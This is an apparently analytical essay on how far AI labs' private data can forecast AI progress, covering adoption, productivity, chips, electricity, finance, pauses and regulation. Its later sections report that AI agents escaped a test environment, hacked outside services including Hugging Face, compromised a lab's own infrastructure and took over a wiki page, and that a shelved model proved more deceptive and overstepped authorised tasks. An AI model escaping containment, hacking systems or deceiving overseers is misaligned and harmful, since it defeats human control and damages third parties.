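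Call-centre employment should show an effect early, because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. A fall would not prove that chatbots had caused it, though, because companies also move call centres to cheaper countries. A lab can count the questions its models answer, but it would need its customers' payroll records to find out whether they had cut staff, moved the work abroad or started answering questions they used to ignore.

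Interviews can reveal some of how companies take up AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Less hiring reduces employment gradually. If 10% of a firm's employees leave each year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5% a year without dismissing anyone. Layoff statistics would not show this decline, and young people looking for a first job would feel it most. However, the sample included only Anthropic's customers, and managers may be reluctant to discuss layoffs with a supplier.

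### Electricity, computers and the case for delay

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for long delays in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power companies began supplying electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get their big productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to rebuild old factories that still worked.

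David thought computers might follow the same pattern. Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, decades after large firms had bought their first computers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an explanation based on measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major technology also invest in new procedures, training and software. Statisticians count the labour that goes into this work but miss much of what it produces.

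Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures, so measured output falls from 100 to 90 and productivity appears to drop by 10%. The next year, all 100 return to their normal work and produce 115 units. Productivity now appears to jump by 28%, although the lasting gain is 15%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Weak figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with either large gains later or none at all. Productivity statistics alone can't distinguish the two, and neither can a lab's records unless customers tell the lab how much time they are spending on redesign.

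AI companies accept part of this history. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) states that technologies from steam engines to semiconductors created significant economic value only after firms put them to use at scale. In an earlier edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that AI was spreading in a pattern similar to that of 20th-century technologies, concentrated in a few places and tasks, but faster and more intensely.

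### Why AI might spread faster

An AI agent can do part of its own integration, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The agent can write the software that connects two databases, document a firm's procedures and answer employees' questions about the new system. As agents improve, the same integration project should need fewer specialists and less time. AI is also easier to deliver than machinery. A firm that already has Claude can switch to a better model in days.

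Some steps will not speed up as much. An agent can draft a licence application but can't make the regulator decide sooner. It can list options for dividing a department, but managers still have to choose one and persuade people to accept it. Labs could measure whether AI shortens integration, because they know when a customer signed its contract and when its use became large and regular. They could check whether the time between the two is shorter for firms that joined in 2026 than for similar firms that joined in 2024.

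New firms could avoid reorganising by designing every job around AI from the start. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning that found AI-native start-ups to be smaller, flatter and more focused on engineering than comparable firms. That finding does not show that the start-ups produce more per worker.

Even very productive new firms take time to raise an industry's productivity. Suppose they employ 0.1% of its workers, produce three times as much per worker as older firms, and triple their workforce every year while the industry's total workforce stays the same. After two years they employ 0.9% of workers, and the industry's productivity is only 1.6% higher than at the start. After four years they employ 8.1%, and it is about 16% higher. Tax and business registers would show this growth better than a lab's customer list, since a lab can't see how much business older firms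 are losing.

### The next two years

The two arguments lead to different expectations for the period to the end of 2028. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Measure | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If AI speeds up its own adoption |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Grows by about 2% a year, perhaps less while firms reorganise | Grows by more than 3% a year, even outside the industries building data centres |
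| Jobs in exposed trades | Decline slowly, mostly through reduced hiring | Fall quickly as firms automate departments or lose business to new rivals |
| Time from contract to regular use | Shortens a little | Falls from many months to weeks |
| Medicine, law and other licensed work | AI mostly assists professionals | AI does much more of the work, where regulators allow it |

The middle column is compatible with an automated AI researcher in 2027 and is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also treats AI's capability and how much it is used as separate inputs. Its scenarios for the US economy in 2030 range from business as usual to faster growth than any in history. If growth only doubles, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the scenarios with the fastest growth, wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers.

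Lab revenue would be better evidence of how much AI increases customers' output if it grew large enough. At 3.7-fold a year, Anthropic's run-rate would reach about $1.1 trillion in October 2028, equal to roughly 3% of the US economy. Customers worldwide might cover that by spending less on wages and other software. At tenfold a year, it would reach $8.1 trillion, about a quarter of the US economy, and customers could hardly pay that unless AI had greatly increased what they produced.

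A lab could also test the effect on output directly. When a major new agent is ready, the lab could give it to a randomly chosen half of the business customers who want it and make the others wait six months. A statistical agency could then use tax and payroll records to compare the two groups' sales, hours and hiring, without showing the lab any firm's records. Six months would be too short for firms to reorganise fully, so the agency would have to keep following them after both groups had the agent, when the head start would matter less each month.

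## Chips, electricity and physical work

If AI spreads quickly, serving all the new customers will take many more chips than the world has today, and this shortage limits how much AI companies can build and run. The need for factories, laboratories and patients also limits what even a very capable AI could achieve. For example, someone still has to test an AI-designed drug on patients. AI companies have useful private data about their own share of the chips, but very little about the physical work.

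### How fast chip supply can grow

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a similar pace, a doubling every seven months.

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips, which Nvidia, Google and others design. TSMC expects its 2026 sales to grow by 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). AI computing power can grow much faster than that, partly because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. AI chips are also taking production capacity from other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%.

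AI's share of advanced chipmaking can't grow forever. Second Thoughts calls it conventional wisdom that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking by 2030. After that, AI computing power could grow only about as fast as factories expand and chips improve.

Memory may reach this point sooner. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If that is right, taking every remaining memory chip from phones and laptops would give AI only 45% more memory than it had in 2027.

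Packaging is another bottleneck. AI processors need fast memory right beside them, and TSMC mounts the two together using a process called CoWoS. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan to expand capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of faster growth at first. Either way, capacity would grow by roughly 50% a year or less, so total AI computing power could keep tripling only if each packaged wafer provided much more computing power or other companies packaged many of the chips.

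New factories take longer. In April, TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gave dates for three that will use its 3-nanometre process, which is used for both AI and phone chips. Production would start in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. By October, TSMC had narrowed the Arizona date to the third quarter of 2027 and announced another Tainan factory for the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). In six months of intense demand, TSMC had therefore brought one opening forward slightly and added a factory that was still more than a year from production.

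TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting older equipment and running its factories more efficiently. It also expects output from its newer 2-nanometre process to double in 2027 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). But most of the chips for 2027 and 2028 will come from factories that companies have already built or started building. If AI automates AI research in 2027, it will have to run its experiments on those chips.

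### Electricity and construction

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026. If computing capacity keeps tripling each year and chips do a third more work per watt each year, the power needed would grow 2.25-fold a year, to about 50 gigawatts after two years. That is roughly a tenth of average US electricity consumption, though the chips would be spread around the world.

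In January, Wei told analysts that cloud companies had reassured him about electricity, saying they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck (transcript in TSMC 2026). There are reasons to discount this. Those plans began before ChatGPT, so they probably did not allow for a boom of this size. The cloud companies also wanted TSMC to build more factories, which gave them a reason to play down power problems. But Wei also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and found no serious problem at the time.

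Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that US power plants completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Data centre builders can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site.

Once a site has power, construction can be quick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis began running its first 110,000 processors by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026.

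| Step | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a new chip process, build factories and reach high volume | 5 to 7 years | TSMC |
| Connect a new US power plant | Nearly 5 years | Berkeley Lab |
| Prepare a product for an advanced chip process | 2 to 3 years | TSMC |
| Raise production of that product | 1 to 2 more years | TSMC |
| Obtain packaging equipment | At least 7 to 9 months | Chen |
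| Install delivered chips in a data centre | Weeks to 3 months | Epoch AI |

The short steps can still go wrong. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly kept many of Nvidia's GB200 processors from being installed for months after cloud companies had received them. Sales figures from that period therefore overstated the supply of working chips.

### How one lab can outgrow the world's supply

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX) probably used less than half between them. The rest went to other AI developers and to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

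A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips if the lab takes a larger share of that supply. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The deal gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 280,000 Nvidia H100 processors, nearly a quarter of what it had used at the end of 2025, but did not increase the world's supply of chips.

Suppose a lab starts with 12% of world supply. If its computing power triples every year while world supply doubles, its share grows by a factor of 3/2 each year. These growth rates are illustrative. Epoch AI's estimates of growth for 2025 are about fourfold for OpenAI and threefold for the world, and the last column applies those rates to the same starting share.

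| Years | World supply | Lab's computing power | Lab's share | Share at Epoch AI's estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 200 | 36 | 18% | 16% |
| 2 | 400 | 108 | 27% | 21% |
| 3 | 800 | 324 | 40% | 28% |

The illustrative lab reaches 40% in about three years. At Epoch AI's rates it would take a little over four, because the ratio between the two growth rates is smaller. The time depends on this ratio, not on the lab's growth rate alone.

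The lab's share of new chips rises even faster than its share of the total. In the third year of the illustrative case, the world adds 400 units and the lab takes 216 of them, or 54%. In the fifth year, the lab would need more chips than the world adds, so it would have to take existing ones from other users. Soon after that, its growth would have to slow.

Several labs growing at once would reach the limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for the five developers, which add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is 38% of world supply if chips take about three months to go from sale to use. If all five kept quadrupling their computing power each year while world supply tripled, they would need the entire supply by about spring 2029.

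Growth would slow at that point but need not stop. If chip factories made the same amount of computing power every year, the total would still increase. A stock of 100 units with 100 added each year would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because chips will still improve and labs can train new models without more computing power.

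This limit matters most for forecasts of the 2030s. Someone who expects an automated researcher in 2027 can assume that the leading labs still have room to grow. Someone who extends today's growth in computing power to 2032 is assuming that world chip production will speed up a lot, that labs will find much more efficient methods, or both.

### What a lab knows about its own chips

A lab knows how many chips it has contracted for, when suppliers have promised them, how much of the time its existing chips are busy, and how it divides them between research and customers. Outsiders have to estimate most of this.

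Outsiders can sometimes estimate a lab's computing capacity well. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined this figure with Nvidia's sales mix and the power used by each type of chip to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million.

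The same two approaches give different estimates for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100 equivalents, which Anthropic could replace with a single number.

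Knowing that number would help a forecaster less than the width of the range suggests. The top of the range is about twice the bottom, and a lab that quadruples its computing power every year doubles it in six months. Learning the true figure would therefore move an outsider's estimate by roughly three months of growth in either direction.

The split of computing power between research and customers could matter more, because a lab can change it quickly. OpenAI's split was about even in 2025. If a lab with an even split moved half of its customer capacity to research, its researchers would have 50% more computing power almost at once. Outsiders might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but they couldn't tell how much had gone to research. Epoch AI's estimates don't cover how busy the chips are either, so a lab whose chips sat idle a third of the time would look the same as one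 that used them constantly.

A lab's contracts are a less reliable guide to the future. The lab knows what a supplier has promised it, but not whether the supplier has promised its customers more than it can deliver. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Those companies depend on chip makers, utilities and local officials. A lab can ask suppliers about delays, but it also has to follow public sources such as earnings calls, grid applications and building permits. Epoch AI uses satellite images to follow construction at Colossus 2.

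TSMC knows more about total demand than any lab because it hears from nearly all the large buyers, but it still has to estimate. Wei said that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three labs each expect to win the same contract, each can report its plans honestly and the total will still be too high. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres itself, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. 郑 reports that in October Wei still couldn't say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

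### Waiting that better models cannot remove

An AI system could automate AI research without doing physical experiments. Forecasts that AI will cure diseases, fill factories with robots or take over most of the economy also depend on how long physical work takes. AI can speed up the thinking in such projects, but some of the remaining time is spent waiting for cells to grow, parts to wear out or patients to recover.

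For example, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 2 |
| Make the first doses and start the first trial | 63 |
| Run early trials until the large trial begins | 133 |
| Run the large trial and obtain US emergency authorisation | 144 |

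An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. It might have saved a few more by helping to prepare documents or analyse results. Even an instant review by the US regulator would have saved only 18 days, the time it took to authorise the vaccine after Moderna applied.

Most of the large trial was unavoidable waiting. *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 30,000 volunteers received two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, 28 days apart. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus in everyday life. Of the 196 who fell ill in the main analysis, 185 had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine. The regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the volunteers. The injections and follow-up would have taken about three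 months however clever the designers were.

The case also offers some evidence against expecting long delays. Vaccines had usually taken many years, and this one took less than one. The design took only two days because researchers had already studied related viruses. Developers also overlapped stages they would normally have done one after another, and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. More volunteers would have produced the necessary infections sooner. So people can shorten some waits by spending money or changing procedures, even when better design doesn't help.

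Chipmaking also combines design work with waiting. Wei's estimates imply that a customer needs three to five years to prepare a product for an advanced process and bring it to high volume. If AI halved the preparation time and changed nothing else, the total would fall to two to three and a half years. TSMC already uses AI in its factories, and Wei mentioned a productivity gain of 1% or 2% there. That is valuable to a company of TSMC's size but hardly changes the world's chip supply.

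### Doing fewer experiments

People who expect faster progress can reply that AI doesn't have to speed up each experiment if it can make many of them unnecessary. A good simulation can reject bad designs before anyone builds them. If a model is better than a person at choosing experiments, three of its experiments can also provide as much information as eight of the person's.

A hypothetical project shows how much time this could save. It needs two years of design and analysis, eight six-month rounds of experiments, and a final two-year safety study. The rounds must run in sequence because each depends on the results of the one before.

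| Situation | Design | Experiments | Safety study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| AI makes design instant | 0 | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| AI also reduces eight rounds to three | 0 | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |

Choosing better experiments saves more time here than making design instant. But the safety study now takes up more than half of the project, so further improvements in AI would save less and less time unless regulators accepted a shorter study.

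How much simulation can replace physical testing depends on the subject. Engineers understand circuits well enough to simulate a chip in great detail before making it, though they still make test chips. Nobody can simulate a whole human body accurately enough to replace a clinical trial. Better simulations would need better measurements of the body, many of which would have to come from physical experiments. Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once, which helps when the experiments are independent but not when each one has to wait for the last.

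A lab's logs might show that its model proposes promising experiments, but the drug company or university that runs them knows how many worked and how many it would otherwise have needed. Public trial registries show how long the later stages take. If AI is reducing physical work, projects that use it should need fewer rounds of testing per successful product than similar projects that don't, and only the organisations doing the tests can make that comparison.

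Robots could take over much physical work, but companies have to manufacture them first, however good the control software is. Simulation also helps developers train robots, since they can run thousands of virtual copies at once, but a physical robot has to cope with real friction, soft materials and worn parts.

As an invented example, suppose manufacturers make 100,000 capable general-purpose robots in the first year. If production doubles every year, they will have made about 100 million after ten years, equal to roughly 3% of the world's workers. If it triples every year, they will have made about 3 billion, or nearly one for every worker. Forecasts of automated physical work are therefore very sensitive to how fast production can grow, which depends on supplies of motors and batteries and on how much of the factory work robots can do themselves. Second Thoughts points out that China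 has a commanding lead in making these parts. Manufacturers' orders and trade statistics would show an acceleration in robot production long before it appeared in the records of a lab that trains language models.

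## Investors, regulators and pauses

A funding crisis or a new law could slow AI development within weeks. Data from training runs is a poor guide to such events. A scaling law can predict the results of a larger run, but not whether investors will pay for it or a government will allow it. Most of the people who make those decisions work outside the labs, and there are few past cases to learn from.

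Labs know some of the relevant facts, including how long their cash will last, which contracts they can cancel and whether they plan to slow down. They also know about incidents that could provoke regulators. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

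### Paying for more computing power

A lab pays for computing power with money from customers, lenders and shareholders. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers billions, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers this money if sales fell.

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent. It also recorded a loss of about $80 billion, because it had raised money through notes that were due to become shares, and accounting rules required it to record the rise in its shares' value as a loss even though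 no cash had left the company.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. October's run-rate of $81 billion would cover the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 and leave about $10 billion for wages and all other expenses.

If a shock halved this revenue to $40.5 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $30 billion short in the first year. If the other $729 billion came due evenly over the next six years (an invented schedule), it would owe about $122 billion a year and be $81 billion short each year. Its $131 billion would last a little over two years, or less once wages are included, though the proceeds of the November share sale would extend it. So even a severe loss of customers probably wouldn't force Anthropic to switch off its chips in 2027. It would first affect contracts the company had not yet signed,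 and therefore its growth in 2028 and later.

For a timeline, a financial event counts as a shock if it changes how much computing power a lab can afford over the next year or two. A fall in share price may not do that. Anthropic's shares dipped below their $83 offering price in late November and traded at $98.85 on the 30th, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but a swing of that size hardly matters to a company with so much cash.

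OpenAI depends more on outside money. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports figures that disappointed some of its investors. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Its second-quarter costs were therefore about $2.80 per dollar of revenue, though some of these, such as shares given to staff, may not have used cash. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, says people expect OpenAI to go public in 2027. If that share sale failed, OpenAI might have to cut its plans within months.

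OpenAI's finance staff know its cash balance and minimum payments, so they can work out how bad the market would have to get before the company cut back, but they can't predict the market much better than other investors. A crisis at one lab would also delay that lab more than it delayed the first automated researcher at any lab, because cloud companies could rent the lab's chips to a competitor.

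### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which keeps programs separate from each other. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

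OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. Some RL experiments continued on Astra, its most capable new family of models, but most of their computing power between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI imposed a second set of limits on 7 August because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. It allowed Astra to run only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, this increase offset about 85% of the fall.

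These percentages imply that Astra had only about a quarter of the total before the new limits. If the total was 100 units, the allocation changed roughly like this:

| Models | Before the August limits | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The figures cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, not all its computing power. Within those workloads, a restriction that more than halved the work on one family of models reduced the total by about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to models the restrictions didn't cover, as staff also described. A forecaster who treated the August limits as a halt to research would have overestimated the delay. Only OpenAI could check how much the substitute work contributed to later models.

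Other effects lasted longer than the two weeks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned RL run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to the new environments. It also estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. The same chips could then do only about 83% as much of that work. But a lab that quadruples its computing power every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, makes up for a 20% increase in about seven weeks.

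刘 reports that Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so public release dates would have been a poor way to detect the pause, but OpenAI's staff knew about it weeks before the company explained it. 刘 also quotes sceptics who suspected the pause was marketing, or worried that labs might start blaming safety when a training run had gone badly. Internal training results could show which explanation was right.

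OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

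Lab data would have been very useful for forecasting that release, because the test results existed before the public knew of any problem. The shelving matters less for forecasting capabilities, since GPT-6.1 Astra already existed and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Outsiders who took the missing October release as a sign of stalled progress would have been wrong.

### Proposals to slow down

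Some lab leaders now want to slow development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks if developers used the time well.

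Under the September plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, then democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and finally the US would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz concluded from the October share filing that the company would not slow down alone and that it considered recursive self-improvement central to its business plan.

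Five weeks after that filing, Anthropic did take some steps alone. It postponed its next pretraining run from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

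Public statements had been a poor guide to these decisions. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. People involved in planning the January run presumably knew about the change before investors did, but an employee asked in August might have given the same answer as the company.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such measures would delay AI. A colleague's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would instead cap the share of a company's computing power used to improve capabilities.

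| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
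| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but Lifland's model estimates that it slows overall AI progress by only a few days. The model assumes that research continues during those weeks, so a January run can use better methods than a November one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Moving staff to safety work could also slow capability research.

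A waiting period affects research more directly, because each new model starts helping with its successor later. The delays can add up over several models, which may be why the effect is larger for the later milestone. These estimates are very uncertain and assume the lab applies the rule throughout the acceleration. For the 60-to-90-day period, Lifland also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A company that exempted small updates would be delayed less.

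Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Kahn reports that in September Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and also wanted governments to make the labs' safety frameworks mandatory. Pachocki expected weakening confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

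Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the objections:

- Because loss leaves out RL, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- A lab could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- Labs might shift effort from pretraining to RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

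Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI R&D. If labs adopted such limits, private data would become more useful for predicting pauses. OpenAI could estimate from its small runs when the next model would reach a limit on loss, but it would find it harder to estimate when its monitoring would be good enough for it to continue.

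### Laws and export controls

Legislation could impose much longer delays than these voluntary measures. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Sanders had already threatened Senate action by August. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

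This is where the main proposals stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Possible effect on the pace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops advanced development | Not law; lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |
| Narrower ban on recursive self-improvement | Limits how far AI can automate AI R&D | A stated priority for 2027 |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Requires testing and waiting periods, and lets the government block training or release | An early outline in an essay |
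| MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking technology | Proposals that Amodei wants Congress to pass |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, which may help Casar's proposal. But the president could veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of each house. Lab records contain almost nothing about how legislators will vote, though a lab may know what its lobbyists have heard and whether it is about to disclose an incident that could change votes.

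In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times attributes this difference to pressure on labs to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

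Export controls affect timelines differently from a ban. The US already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants this to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three export bills too, though without having studied their full text. Tighter controls would probably slow Chinese developers. They could also give American labs more room to slow down, since a larger lead would reduce the fear that China would overtake them. Or American labs could buy the chips that China didn't get and move faster. The forecast date for the first automated researcher anywhere might therefore become earlier or later. Chip orders, customs data and Chinese model releases would be better evidence of the effect than an American lab's training logs.

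Disclosures can also change which laws would work. Kaplan revealed that Claude took little computation to train, which backslashN argues is bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking large computing clusters. Inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, and there are many more of those.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A conditional forecast assumes that something will or won't happen, as the AI Futures forecasts assume no pause. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that a government, an investor or a lab slows it down. With two possibilities, the calculation is

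P(milestone) = P(no intervention) × P(milestone if no intervention) + P(intervention) × P(milestone if intervention)

Private findings can raise some parts of this formula and lower others. Suppose a lab discovers that AI is speeding up its research far more than expected. The table gives invented forecasts of whether AI will automate AI research by a certain date.

| Situation | Forecast without intervention | Chance of intervention | Forecast with intervention | Overall forecast |
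|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 50% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| The lab keeps it private | 70% | 20% | 15% | 59% |
| The lab publishes it | 70% | 60% | 15% | 37% |

The discovery makes rapid automation look more feasible in the last two rows. But publishing it makes an intervention so much more likely that the overall forecast falls below its starting point. An analyst who saw the data but didn't account for people's reaction to it would be too confident in an early date.

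Something like this may have started in 2026. Amodei called for slowing down in September, a month after Anthropic had privately estimated its own acceleration. METR published its assessment in November, and Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and waiting period later that month. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. We can't tell from the timing how much METR's findings contributed, but from the beginning, faster progress was part of the case for slowing down. Anthropic expects its published measurements of AI-led research and computing use to shift if labs coordinate on pacing.

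Disclosure could also have the opposite effect. A government that learned how close a lab was to automating research might give it more chips and electricity to stay ahead of China. Reassuring data could reduce support for a law that would otherwise have passed.

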